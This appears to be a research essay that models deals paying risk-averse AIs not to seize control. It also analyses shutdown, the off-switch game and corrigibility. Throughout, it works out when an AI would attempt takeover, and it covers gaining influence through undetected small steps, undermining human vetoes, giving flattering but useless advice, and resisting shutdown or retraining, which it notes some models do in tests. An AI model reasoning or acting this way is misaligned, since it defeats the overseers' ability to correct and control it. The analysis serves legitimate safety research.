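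The plan therefore depends on a period when AIs can do this work but are still less sure of seizing control than of being paid. Thornley argues that what people could buy in that period would be very valuable. Mallen thinks the proposal could be a good backup if misalignment seems very likely, the AIs have less than about an 80% chance of seizing control, and developers cannot pause. If that chance were exactly 80%, an AI with α = 0.01 that was 90% sure of being paid would need an offer of about $220 to prefer the pay to trying to seize control.

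### Delaying an attempt

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion of the Forethought report that people might prefer early AIs to take risks. Attempts to seize control that were very unlikely to succeed would expose misaligned systems and could persuade governments and companies to act. Cautious AIs might instead do nothing, or accept deals, until an attempt was likely to work.

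The payment model compares a single attempt with a single payment, so it leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a risk-averse AI has a 50% chance of success now, expects a 95% chance in a year, and is 90% sure of being paid. It would do best to collect payment for a year and then attempt to seize control. A risk-neutral AI would also wait if it expected to still be running in a year. An AI that expected its developers to replace or retrain it before then would have more reason to act early, and payment could change its decision.

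Thornley answers that relying on failed attempts is dangerous. A risk-neutral AI would try only if it had some chance of winning, which Thornley puts above 1% using another researcher's illustrative figures. The attempt would probably have to make a lot of progress before the evidence was convincing, and an AI could disguise a failed attempt as an effort to help humanity.

Payments could produce evidence more safely. Anyone with access to the AI could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and say they would regard any other use as proof of misalignment. A misaligned AI that was free to keep the money would spend it on something else. MacAskill makes a similar argument in Forethought's newsletter, where a reader worried that the proposal would remove early warnings. An AI that revealed its misalignment for money would provide much the same warning without the damage.

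Greenblatt still expects people to take a failed attempt to seize control far more seriously than evidence from a deal in a laboratory. That seems right, at least for governments, which have little reason to be alarmed by how an AI spends $100. If an AI took a deal, companies might also retrain it until it refused such deals, which could select for more worrying motives. Greenblatt adds that a misaligned AI might become too cautious to reveal anything, even for payment.

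Despite these doubts, Greenblatt would on balance prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones, perhaps keeping some risk-neutral ones for experiments. Delay is also useful if people spend the extra time learning to align stronger systems. If they only make the systems stronger, the AI's chance of seizing control will eventually exceed the threshold at which it would try.

### Slow ways of gaining influence

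An AI could also seize control through many small steps, such as making itself indispensable to a company or gradually shifting public opinion, which could be much safer for it than a sudden attempt. A plan with 100 steps, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of detection, has about a 1% chance of failing. An AI certain of a $394 salary would accept up to a 1.9% chance of losing it in return for control, so it would go ahead with this plan. An AI certain of $800 would accept only about a 0.03% chance, so the same plan would be too risky.

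These figures are based on the assumption that the AI loses everything if it is detected. If people merely reversed a suspicious step and went on paying, the AI would have nothing to lose by trying, and any chance of extra influence would make the step worth taking. The salary deters only steps that people would notice and punish by ending the payments.

Forethought discusses one slow route, in which AIs save their pay and gradually buy up the economy. It considers this almost impossible because such AIs would be extremely reluctant to invest in anything risky. A standard calculation supports this. If an asset earns an average of μ more per year than a safe deposit, and its returns are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a CARA agent puts

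μ/(ασ²)

into it. With μ = 5%, σ = 20% and α = 0.01, that is $125, whether the agent has a thousand dollars or a billion. The extra income would average $6.25 a year.

But an AI does not need investments to gain influence. Forethought expects AIs to run companies, advise world leaders and do much of the world's work anyway. It compares their wages to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds little to their ability to stage a coup but may make them less inclined to. The comparison is a good answer to the worry that wages would make AIs dangerous. It is less reassuring about an AI that gains power by doing its job well, since that AI might never have to risk its wages.

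### Offers and threats from outsiders

If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, a foreign government, a criminal or another AI might try to buy it too. Forethought argues that the developers would usually have the advantage because the AI would trust them more. An outsider's message might be a test, and the outsider might never pay. If the AI thought an outsider had at most a 50% chance of keeping its promise, it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developers, even if the outsider offered the whole universe.

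An outsider whom the AI trusts more than its developers could win it over by offering less than they do. If the AI is 90% sure that its developers will pay it $394 and 95% sure that the outsider will pay what it promises, the outsider needs to offer only $264. Risk aversion protects against extravagant promises from people the AI does not trust, but it makes the AI easier to bribe if its developers have a record of breaking their word.

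Threats are harder to deal with. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asks what the AI would do if an adversary threatened to destroy its data centres unless it helped with a takeover. Thornley replies that developers can make a more credible threat to stop paying the AI, because they can watch it closely and build a record of keeping their commitments. The adversary may not be able to tell whether the AI has obeyed, and destroying a data centre is much harder than withholding a salary.

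Thornley also gives a rule for threats to bring about something the AI regards as terrible. The AI could use its pay to offset some of the harm, for example by achieving part of its goal before the adversary acts. The worst outcome then requires the adversary to carry out the threat and the AI's efforts to offset it to fail. If E is the chance that the adversary acts and F is the chance that those efforts fail, the AI gives in when

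E(refuse)/E(give in) > F(give in)/F(refuse).

Suppose the adversary would act 2% of the time if the AI refused and 1% if it gave in. The left side is then 2. If the AI's efforts would fail 90% of the time without its salary and 10% with it, the right side is 9. The AI refuses because 2 is less than 9.

Wei Dai replies that some threatened losses could not be offset. In the report's example of an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, an adversary could threaten to launch a huge number of red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth. Money would be useless afterwards, so the right side would be about 1. The AI would then give in even if the threat was very unlikely to be carried out, as long as refusing made that more likely. CARA utility is bounded above but not below, so a small chance of a sufficiently bad outcome can outweigh everything the AI might gain.

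Thornley suggests that developers could pay the AI extra for reporting threats, which would help it offset some of the harm in advance. They could also send it many fake threats as tests and commit to a tiny chance of making red paperclips themselves if it gave in to one. Thornley is unsure whether developers would consider that ethical.

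## Seizing control to escape catastrophe and unpredictability

In the payment model, an AI that cooperates risks only its pay. But an AI with its own goals also has a stake in what people do with the world. They might retrain it to have different goals, destroy what it values in a war, or build another AI that does so. The AI faces these dangers as long as people are in charge, and paying it doesn't make people more predictable. One commenter on the Forethought report argues that a strong AI would best reduce its risk by taking over decisively, so that people could no longer interfere. If so, cooperating would be riskier for the AI than taking control, and making it more risk-averse would make it more dangerous.

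CARA utility seems prone to this problem because it is bounded above but not below. Forethought describes an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its score s is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, each dollar it spends raises the score by one, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01s). This AI would rather accept 157 red paperclips for certain than take a gamble that would almost certainly give it an unlimited supply of blue ones but has a one-in-100-million chance of giving it 2,000 red ones.

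Forethought argues that an agent this averse to catastrophe would not seize control, even if doing so could prevent one, provided that the agent can use its pay to make the catastrophe less bad.

### A catastrophe that pay can soften

The example starts from the earlier choice between a 50% chance of control and a 51% chance of $394, and adds an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that brings 2,000 red paperclips. Successful control prevents the catastrophe. The $394 does not, but it lets the AI make 394 blue paperclips, which raises its score in a catastrophe from −2,000 to −1,606.

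| Outcome | Score | Attempt to seize control | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no pay | −2,000 | 10% | 9.8% |
| Catastrophe, with pay | −1,606 | – | 10.2% |
| No catastrophe, no pay | 0 | 40% | 39.2% |
| No catastrophe, with pay | 394 | – | 40.8% |
| Control | Vast | 50% | – |

The attempt halves the overall chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, yet the AI cooperates. A CARA agent wants the average of e^(−0.01s) to be as low as possible. This quantity is about 485 million for a score of −2,000 and 9.4 million for a score of −1,606. It is at most 1 for every other outcome, so those hardly matter. In millions, the averages are

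attempt: 0.10 × 485.17 = 48.517

cooperate: 0.098 × 485.17 + 0.102 × 9.44 = 48.509.

Cooperation is only slightly better, because the comparison is almost entirely between a 10% and a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe that the AI has no money to offset.

The same steps give the payment needed for a catastrophe of any large size R. The AI cooperates if

0.10e^(αR) > 0.098e^(αR) + 0.102e^(αR − αx).

Dividing by e^(αR) removes R, and solving for x gives

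x > (1/α) ln[0.102/(0.10 − 0.098)] = 100 ln 51 ≈ 393.18.

Paying the AI $394 is enough whether the possible catastrophe is 2,000 red paperclips or 2 million, and the same amount was enough when no catastrophe was possible. The payment works here as self-insurance, while an attempt to seize control is self-protection and could still end in the worst outcome.

### Unpredictability in the long run

People can also be unpredictable in less dramatic ways. Suppose the AI spends its pay on making paperclips. This puts some people in slightly different places, which changes when others conceive children and therefore who is born later. The personalities and decisions of these later people could greatly affect how many paperclips the world eventually makes. Cooperation is then a gamble over the number of paperclips even if the AI is certain to be paid, and so is a failed attempt to seize control.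 After a successful attempt, the number no longer depends much on people.

Forethought works out how much this matters when control is worth 1,000 extra paperclips. Without any long-run uncertainty, the AI cooperates if

0.49 + 0.51e^(−αx) < 0.5 + 0.5e^(−1000α),

which requires a payment of about $392.95. Now add a random number of paperclips Y to every outcome except successful control, and let M be the average of e^(−αY). The uncertainty multiplies three of the four terms by M:

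M(0.49 + 0.51e^(−αx)) < 0.5M + 0.5e^(−1000α).

Dividing by M and rearranging gives

e^(−αx) < 0.01/0.51 + 0.5e^(−1000α)/(0.51M).

More uncertainty means a larger M, which shrinks the last term. In the worst case that term vanishes and the AI needs 100 ln 51, or about $393.18, so an extra 23 cents covers any amount of long-run uncertainty.

The difference is so small because 1,000 paperclips already bring the AI very close to its maximum utility. A larger prize makes the difference smaller still, and if the payment is already big enough to deter the AI whatever the prize, it doesn't need to increase at all. The same formula covers the catastrophe in the earlier example, where Y is −2,000 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, which makes M about 97 million.

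### What the result depends on

A CARA agent measures how bad an outcome is by e^(−αs), and

e^(−α(s + x)) = e^(−αx) · e^(−αs).

A payment of x therefore makes every outcome less bad by the same factor. For $394 and α = 0.01, the factor is about 51, whether the AI faces 20 red paperclips or 2 million.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that the payment arrives. When M is large, the AI compares M(1 − p) for the attempt with M(1 − q + qe^(−αx)) for cooperation. M cancels, and the AI cooperates if

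q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p.

This is the condition from the basic payment model, so pay must still be more likely than successful control. If the chance of payment in the catastrophe example fell from 51% to 49%, cooperating would leave a 10.2% chance of catastrophe without pay. Trying to seize control would leave only a 10% chance, and no sum of money could make up the difference.

M cancels only if the same dangers follow cooperation and a failed attempt, and that is a strong assumption. An AI might expect a failed attempt to frighten people into being more careful, which would make the world safer for its paperclips. If cooperating instead makes M larger by a factor of k, then even a very large payment works only when

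k < (1 − p)/(1 − q).

In the example, the limit is 0.50/0.49, or about 1.02. The AI would attempt to seize control if it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20% after a failed attempt but 20.5% if it cooperated. The error could also be in the other direction, since a failed attempt might start a war.

Raising the chance of payment to 90% raises the limit on k to 5, so a fairly large payment would still work if cooperating tripled the chance of catastrophe. But even this limit can allow only a small increase in long-run uncertainty. If Y is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then M = e^(α²σ²/2), and when σ is 1,000 paperclips, increasing it by just 1.6% multiplies M by 5. It is hard to see how an AI could estimate the world's long-run output of paperclips that precisely, so the 23 cents is reassuring only if the AI treats the uncertainty as the same in both cases.

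Forethought finds similar limits for an AI deciding whether to follow an instruction that raises the risk of catastrophe. If the AI expects to receive and spend its pay in half of all catastrophes, it will tolerate a doubling of the risk. At 90% it will tolerate a tenfold increase, and at 99.9% a thousandfold increase. When the original risk is tiny, an instruction could raise it more than a thousandfold.

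### Agents with other kinds of risk aversion

A CVaR agent often makes the opposite choice in the same catastrophe example. With τ = 0.2, it attempts to seize control because the worst fifth of cases averages −1,000 after an attempt and −1,799 if it cooperates. After an attempt, those cases are split equally between −2,000 and 0. If the agent cooperates, they are all catastrophes, though pay offsets part of the loss in about half of them.

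| Fraction of cases, τ | Attempt | Cooperate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2,000 | −2,000 | Indifferent |
| 0.1 | −2,000 | −1,992 | Cooperate |
| 0.2 | −1,000 | −1,799 | Attempt |
| 0.4 | −500 | −900 | Attempt |

The agent cooperates only if τ is between 0.098 and about 0.1005. Below that range, the worst cases it considers are all unsoftened catastrophes, whichever option it chooses. Above it, the agent values preventing a catastrophe much more than softening one. A CVaR agent is risk-neutral within its worst cases, so it values raising a score from −2,000 to −1,606 at exactly 394 and prevention at 2,000.

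Paying this agent more can work, but the price depends on the size of the catastrophe. With τ = 0.2, a payment x improves the 10.2% of cases in which the agent faces the catastrophe and also gets paid, and this must make up for the extra 10% chance of catastrophe. So 0.102x must exceed 0.1R, and the payment must be more than about 98% of the damage. That is $1,961 for 2,000 red paperclips and about $1.96 million for 2 million, compared with $394 for the CARA agent in both cases.

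An agent that dislikes variance itself has a different problem with long-run uncertainty. Take a mean-variance agent with λ = 0.005, and let Y have an average of 0 and a variance of V. Cooperating exposes the agent to all of this variance, while an attempt removes it half the time. An unreliable payment also adds variance of its own, so the best offer, about $204, is worth only 52 to the agent. The two options are then worth

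attempt: −750 − 0.0025V

cooperate: at most 52 − 0.005V.

The agent tries to seize control once the standard deviation of Y exceeds about 566 paperclips, and developers cannot prevent this by offering more money at the same 51% reliability.

Forethought expects even very loose approximations of CARA to make deals possible. That is plausible when the AI has only its pay to lose. When the AI also fears a catastrophe, the form of its risk aversion matters, and training that instills the wrong form could lead it to prefer control to cooperation.

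### When pay cannot soften the catastrophe

The calculations so far assume that money still helps in a catastrophe. Forethought mentions an AI that values safety research and fears an outcome that destroys all of it. Anything this AI had bought with its pay would presumably be destroyed too. It would then face a 20% chance of a catastrophe that its pay could not soften if it cooperated, compared with 10% if it tried to seize control, so it would try to seize control.

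Wei Dai describes a universe in which an all-out war decides whether the universe ends up full of red paperclips or free of them. Money is then almost worthless to the AI until it has enough for a real chance of winning. Thornley agrees that an AI with this belief would care only about winning, but considers the belief unlikely. Thornley adds that even a fairly small probability that resources could soften the catastrophe would restore the AI's usual attitude to risk.

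However, a small chance f that money helps in a catastrophe might not be enough to keep the AI from seizing control. The AI's chance of both receiving the money and being able to use it is qf, which must exceed p. Against an attempt with a 50% chance of success, f must be above 56% if the pay is 90% reliable and above 98% if it is 51% reliable.

The catastrophe that the AI fears may also stop its pay. One commenter expects governments to nationalise AI before it becomes even slightly superhuman, and thinks they would be much harder to make deals with than companies. A government might cancel the payments and retrain the AI at the same time. Suppose the overall chance of payment is still 51%, but only 40% if the catastrophe happens. Cooperation then leaves a 12% chance of catastrophe without pay, and the AI prefers trying to seize control, however much it is offered. Developers could weaken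 this link by paying early and letting the AI spend the money at once, since paperclips made this year still count if people turn against the AI next year.

Forethought warns that an AI that cares only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of an even worse fate. It therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints. An AI whose goal is to follow instructions and respect rules would be much safer, because it would regard serious disobedience as a catastrophe in itself.

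### Dangers that build up over time

An AI that leaves people in charge accepts some risk every year, whereas an attempt to seize control is a single gamble in which it may only have to avoid detection once. Wei Dai argues that this difference will eventually favour escape. The developers could wipe out the AI's wealth on purpose or by accident, through human error, institutional decay or a change in politics, and such a loss is almost certain over a long enough period.

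Thornley replies that this AI is effectively short-sighted. At any moment it badly wants about $400 more than it has and cares very little about anything beyond that. At $10 a day it will get the next $400 in 40 days, probably well before any disaster, whereas a failed escape would cost it that money now.

A simple model supports Thornley's reply if the AI spends its pay as it arrives. Suppose it earns d dollars a day until a disaster ends the payments, and the disaster has a constant chance h of happening each day. The average of e^(−α × total pay) is then approximately h/(h + αd), so the AI attempts to seize control only if

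p > αd/(h + αd).

| Daily pay | 5% chance of disaster a year | 1% chance of disaster a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 88% | 9% |
| $10 | 99.9% | 91% |
| $400 | More than 99.99% | 99.8% |

*Chance of success above which an AI with α = 0.01 attempts to seize control*

At $10 a day and a 5% yearly risk, the AI wouldn't accept even a 0.2% chance of failure, even though disaster is certain to come eventually. Ten cents a day, which was enough in the basic model, offers much less protection when disaster could come soon.

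Wei Dai's argument is much stronger if the AI saves its money and the disaster destroys the savings. The AI will then end up with nothing no matter how long it works, so any chance of a secure escape is worth taking. Savings deter an AI from misbehaving, but they also give it something to protect from people.

### Rival AIs

The AI's main worry may be other AIs rather than people. Another commenter imagines an AI that has just "woken up" with friendly human handlers beside it. It knows the same technology is now available elsewhere, so other AIs may have woken up a few days ago or may do so within days. One of them might seize control first. The commenter concludes that, whether or not the AI is risk-averse, its best option might be to grab power despite a substantial chance that its handlers would notice.

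The threat of a rival taking over gives the AI a reason to hurry only if acting now would stop the rival. Suppose the AI has a 65% chance of seizing control if it tries and a 90% chance of receiving a large payment if it cooperates, but there is a 30% chance that a rival will take over first and end all payments. The chance of payment is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If an immediate attempt would stop the rival, the AI's chance of success stays at 65%, so it makes the attempt. If the attempt would not stop the rival, the AI's chance of success also falls by 30%, to about 46%, so it cooperates.

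The speed of payment matters too. An AI that earns $10 a day has $30 after three days, which brings it to 26% of its maximum utility. If developers paid it $800 on the first day, it would have most of what it wanted even if a rival won the next week. But it could not lose money it had already spent, so the payment would not affect its next decision. To deter the AI while rivals were close, developers would have to keep paying it at a high rate. In the model above, with a 1% daily chance that a rival takes over, a wage of $400 a day raises the threshold from 91% to 99.8%.

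An AI that is content with quick pay may also do too little about rivals that threaten everyone. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of an AI that advises people on how to make a much stronger successor safe. If the AI gives flattering but useless advice, it earns $500 today, but then the successor escapes and crushes it. Honest advice might prevent this, but people might reject it and pay nothing. Byrnes points out that the AI gives the useless advice because it accepts a later catastrophe in return for money now, which is also why it declines to seize control.

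Thornley proposes paying the $500 whether or not people take the advice, as long as the AI does what they ask and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. The AI would receive a bonus later if people survived and judged its work good. Honest advice is then the better choice, because only it offers a chance of the bonus. But the incentive is weak because an AI with α = 0.01 and $500 already secure is within 0.7% of its maximum utility, so even a huge bonus adds very little. That is enough if the AI has nothing to lose by working honestly, but almost any competing motive could outweigh it.

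Rival AIs are less of a threat if their developers also pay them reliably. If no developer does, each AI may act early because it expects the others to, much as states that fear one another may arm or attack first.

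## Accepting shutdown and correction

If an AI leaves people in charge, they can switch it off. Risk aversion gives the agent a stronger reason to prevent shutdown if that is the worst outcome it faces. But if continuing to run could lead to something worse, a risk-averse agent may choose shutdown as the safe option.

### Where shutdown ranks

Suppose the 10% chance of getting nothing in the hazard gamble from the first section is the chance that people shut the agent down. The more risk-averse a CARA agent is, the more it will give up to remove that chance completely.

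Now suppose that running pays 100 if things go well and −100 if they go badly, while shutdown pays 0. If the chance of things going badly is p, a CARA agent prefers shutdown when

p > 1/(1 + e^(100α)).

A risk-neutral agent prefers shutdown only if p is above 50%. The threshold is 27% for α = 0.01 and 0.7% for α = 0.05.

An agent's ranking of shutdown depends on its goal. An agent that only counts the paperclips it makes can't do worse than zero, so it ranks early shutdown at the bottom. An agent that also counts harm ranks some outcomes below shutdown. But shutdown is safe only if the harm would come from the agent's own actions. The AI in the previous section that tries to avoid red paperclips made by others would gain nothing from shutdown, because the danger would remain and the AI could no longer limit the harm.

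### The off-switch game

One way to make shutdown acceptable is to give the agent the goal of helping people while leaving it unsure what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants U to be high but doesn't know its value. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
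- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human who knows U allows the action only if it does no harm, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is higher. On average, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

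Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once averages 2, while waiting for the human averages 6, because the human vetoes the action when it would lose 10. In both cases, waiting yields at least as much as acting at once or not acting at all. Every expected-utility agent that prefers more to less therefore defers to the human, however risk-averse it is.

Other risk-averse agents may not prefer to wait. A worst-case agent is indifferent between waiting and switching itself off, since the worst outcome of each is 0. A mean-variance agent with λ above 0.25 switches itself off, because the chance of gaining 10 adds too much variance.

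### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 10 with probability 0.6(1 − ε), −10 with probability 0.4ε, and 0 otherwise. A risk-neutral agent values waiting at 6 − 10ε, so it waits if ε is below 40% and otherwise acts without asking.

For an agent with CARA utility over what the action is worth to the human, waiting is better than acting if

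ε/(1 − ε) < (2/3)e^(10α),

and better than switching itself off if

ε/(1 − ε) < 1.5e^(−10α).

| Agent | Highest error rate at which it waits | What it does above that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 40% | Acts |
| CARA, α = 0.02 | 45% | Acts |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | 36% | Switches itself off |
| CARA, α = 0.3 | 7% | Switches itself off |
| CARA, α = 0.5 | 1% | Switches itself off |
| Worst-case | 0% | Switches itself off |

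A little risk aversion makes the agent more willing to defer, because acting alone could go badly. The limit rises to 50% near α = 0.04, where acting and switching off are equally attractive to the agent. Beyond that point the limit falls, because the human might approve a bad action, and the agent can rule this out only by switching itself off. A very risk-averse agent therefore switches itself off without asking the human, which is safe but makes the agent useless.

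If the human sometimes blocks good actions but never approves bad ones, waiting can't leave the agent worse off than switching itself off. The CARA agents with α of 0.1 or more would then wait for the human's decision even if the human blocked 99% of good actions. A very risk-averse agent therefore does better with an overcautious overseer than with one who makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

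People may also be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human whose odds of making a mistake are e^(−|U|/β), where a larger β means the human is less reliable. Their robot might bypass such a human if the action looks good on average, or switch itself off if the action looks bad. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

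With this kind of human, a CARA agent facing a gamble of plus or minus s, at the same 60/40 odds, prefers waiting to switching itself off if

e^(−s/β) < 1.5e^(−αs).

If α is at most 1/β, this holds however high the stakes are. If α is larger, the agent's aversion to a loss grows faster than the human's reliability as the stakes rise. With β = 5 and α = 0.3, the agent stops deferring and switches itself off once the stakes s exceed about 4.

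### When the human knows less

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot does for any beliefs about the action and the human's irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. That choice still depends on how much the robot trusts the human.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a little doubt about a person's answer can be enough for an agent to act without asking. In one example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so its expected value is 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first raises the expected value to 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the answer is misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. Risk aversion over Alice's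 utility makes Rob more willing to ask, raising the limit to 1.7% for a CARA agent with α = 0.01 and to 8.2% with α = 0.1.

Neth also points out that an agent can be willing to learn from a human without deferring to her. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, Rob would be happy to hear what Alice thinks but would book the hotel whatever she said. Designers would now need to give Rob sensible beliefs about human preferences, although the off-switch game was meant to spare them from having to specify those preferences correctly.

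Some risk-averse agents may not even want free information. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good implies that such information never makes an expected-utility agent worse off on average, provided the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. This applies to CARA agents. But Neth notes that agents that depart from expected utility by giving extra weight to the worst case sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them.

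The human may also lack facts that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that helps someone delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
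|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

*Value of running the code*

If the AI always asks, the human's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. A CARA AI with α above about 0.61 would instead discard old code and ask only about new code, because old code's possible payoff of −1 would outweigh its possible +3. It still wouldn't ask about old code, since the human would approve it only on version 2.0, where it fails.

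Garber and colleagues show that the AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, but that telling the human more, without telling them everything, can make the AI defer less often.

### When the agent is sure of its goal

All these reasons to defer depend on the agent expecting the human's answer to help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot remains under the supervision of an imperfect human only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's utility, rather than relying on a single best guess.

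Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting pays 10, and waiting averages 10(1 − ε). Any chance of a mistaken veto is then a reason not to wait, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove. The veto protects the robot from nothing and is only a hazard, so a more risk-averse robot will pay more to remove it. (Some current language models do resist shutdown in tests, and according to *ShutdownMod* (2026) the reasons they give include putting their task first.)

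Clark argues that override is a disadvantage in this way for an agent with almost any goal that takes time to achieve, but allows an important exception. An agent that is sure of its goal can still expect to make mistakes in pursuing it. If people would catch those mistakes, the agent has a reason to preserve their veto, but only if they judge mistakes by the agent's own goal. People who veto a paperclip maker's plans because the plans would hurt someone aren't correcting its mistakes about how to make paperclips.

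An agent that sincerely cares about human welfare may still undermine the veto. Clark notes that such an agent would defeat its own purpose by killing everyone, but it could make itself indispensable or influence the few people who can override it so that they never do. This would harm few people and might not reduce total welfare by much. But if welfare includes people's control over how they are governed, undermining the veto would harm the whole population, which could deter the agent much more strongly.

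Clark also argues that the incentive weakens as override becomes less likely. If an override would reduce the agent's payoff by 100 and has a 1% chance of happening, a risk-neutral agent would give up at most 1 to rule it out. A CARA agent would give up at most 1.7 if α = 0.01, but 54 if α = 0.1. A low risk of override therefore does little to weaken the incentive for an extremely risk-averse agent that can prevent override with certainty.

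### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's main theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under several conditions, including that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button for its own sake, the agent will prevent the pressing if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, press the button itself if it prefers shutdown, and leave the button alone only if it values the two exactly equally.

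Risk aversion doesn't make an agent indifferent between running and being shut down. In the earlier example, where running is worth 100 or −100, suppose the chance of −100 is 20%. The agent with α = 0.01 stops anyone from pressing the button, and the agent with α = 0.05 presses it itself.

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong. If it raised the agent's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 30%, the agent with α = 0.01 would switch from preventing shutdown to seeking it, while a risk-neutral agent would carry on. Risk aversion can therefore make an agent more responsive to a warning, as long as the agent cares about the harm that people are warning about. Thorstad also sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

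Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could justify disobedience. But if the agent is uncertain whether it will succeed in obeying, it would sacrifice any amount of useful work under this rule for a tiny increase in the chance of obedience.

### No preference about when to shut down

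*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a different solution, which is that the agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, so the agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Given a direct choice between a short life and a long one, it picks at random, and it still does so if one of them gets better.

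A real agent is never certain how long it will run. Thornley argues that it would therefore compare its options separately for each possible length, and would never give up anything merely to make one length more likely than another. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is more likely to run longer.

| | Allow | Resist |
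|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short life | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a short life | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long life | 3 | 2 |

Resisting shutdown gives an average of 1.8 paperclips and allowing it gives 1.2, so an ordinary risk-neutral agent resists. A POST agent allows shutdown because this gives it one more paperclip than resisting would, whether its life is short or long.

An ordinary CARA agent also allows shutdown if α is above about 2.06 per paperclip, because resisting carries a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. But if resistance failed only one time in a million, a CARA agent with α = 2.5 would resist. The POST agent would still allow shutdown, since its choice doesn't depend on how well resistance works.

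Thornley suggests training agents to do this by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose the same length, without letting them remember their earlier choices. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents trained this way collected coins on a small grid. The agents were almost equally likely to choose each game length, and they collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

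Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If pressing a button extends the game and brings more coins within reach, an ordinary agent learns to press it, while a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time. The more coins the agent gives up, the less useful it is.

### Adding risk aversion to the proposal

Thornley's proposal puts few limits on the agent's preferences among lives of the same length, so they can be risk-averse. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. Designers could give it CARA utility over the resources it gains within each length of life. The agent would still allow shutdown in the paperclip example, because any increasing utility function ranks 1 above 0 and 3 above 2.

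But the combination could weaken other safeguards. Ordinary risk-averse agents can be reluctant to seize control because they might fail and lose their pay. An agent that ignores changes in its chances of shutdown may not count shutdown, the most likely consequence of failure, as a loss.

Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 would earn $40 in a short life and $400 in a long one. If it tries to seize control, success brings a long life and a vast sum, and failure brings immediate shutdown with no pay. A neutral agent gives each length of life a fixed weight, even when its actions change how likely each length is. Trying to seize control would therefore give it the vast sum instead of $400 in a long life, and nothing instead of $40 in a short one. If the weight it gives to a short life is below about 5.3%, it makes the attempt, even with only a 5% chance of success.

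Developers could restore the deterrent by punishing a failed attempt with lost pay while leaving the agent running under close guard. The agent could then have a long life whether its attempt failed or succeeded. If half of its long lives after an attempt were unpaid, their expected utility would be 0.5, compared with 0.98 for cooperating, so the agent would cooperate.

### Correction without shutdown

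People often want to correct an AI and keep using it. Thorstad notes that Soares and colleagues (2015) aimed for corrigibility, which is broader than accepting shutdown. A corrigible agent also lets programmers alter it, doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it later.

*Human Control* (2023) concentrates on a single shutdown instruction, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. Developers could switch the agent off and then change it. But if the agent expects this and cares about what happens after shutdown, it may no longer see shutdown as safe, because a modified version might work against its goal rather than merely stop helping it.

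The AI from the previous section will make 100 blue paperclips if people leave it alone and no paperclips if they shut it down permanently. If they retrain it, it has a 90% chance of making 200 blue paperclips and a 10% chance of making 300 red ones. Retraining has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 300 = 150, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it to being left alone. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values retraining at about −76, so it would rather be shut down permanently than be retrained.

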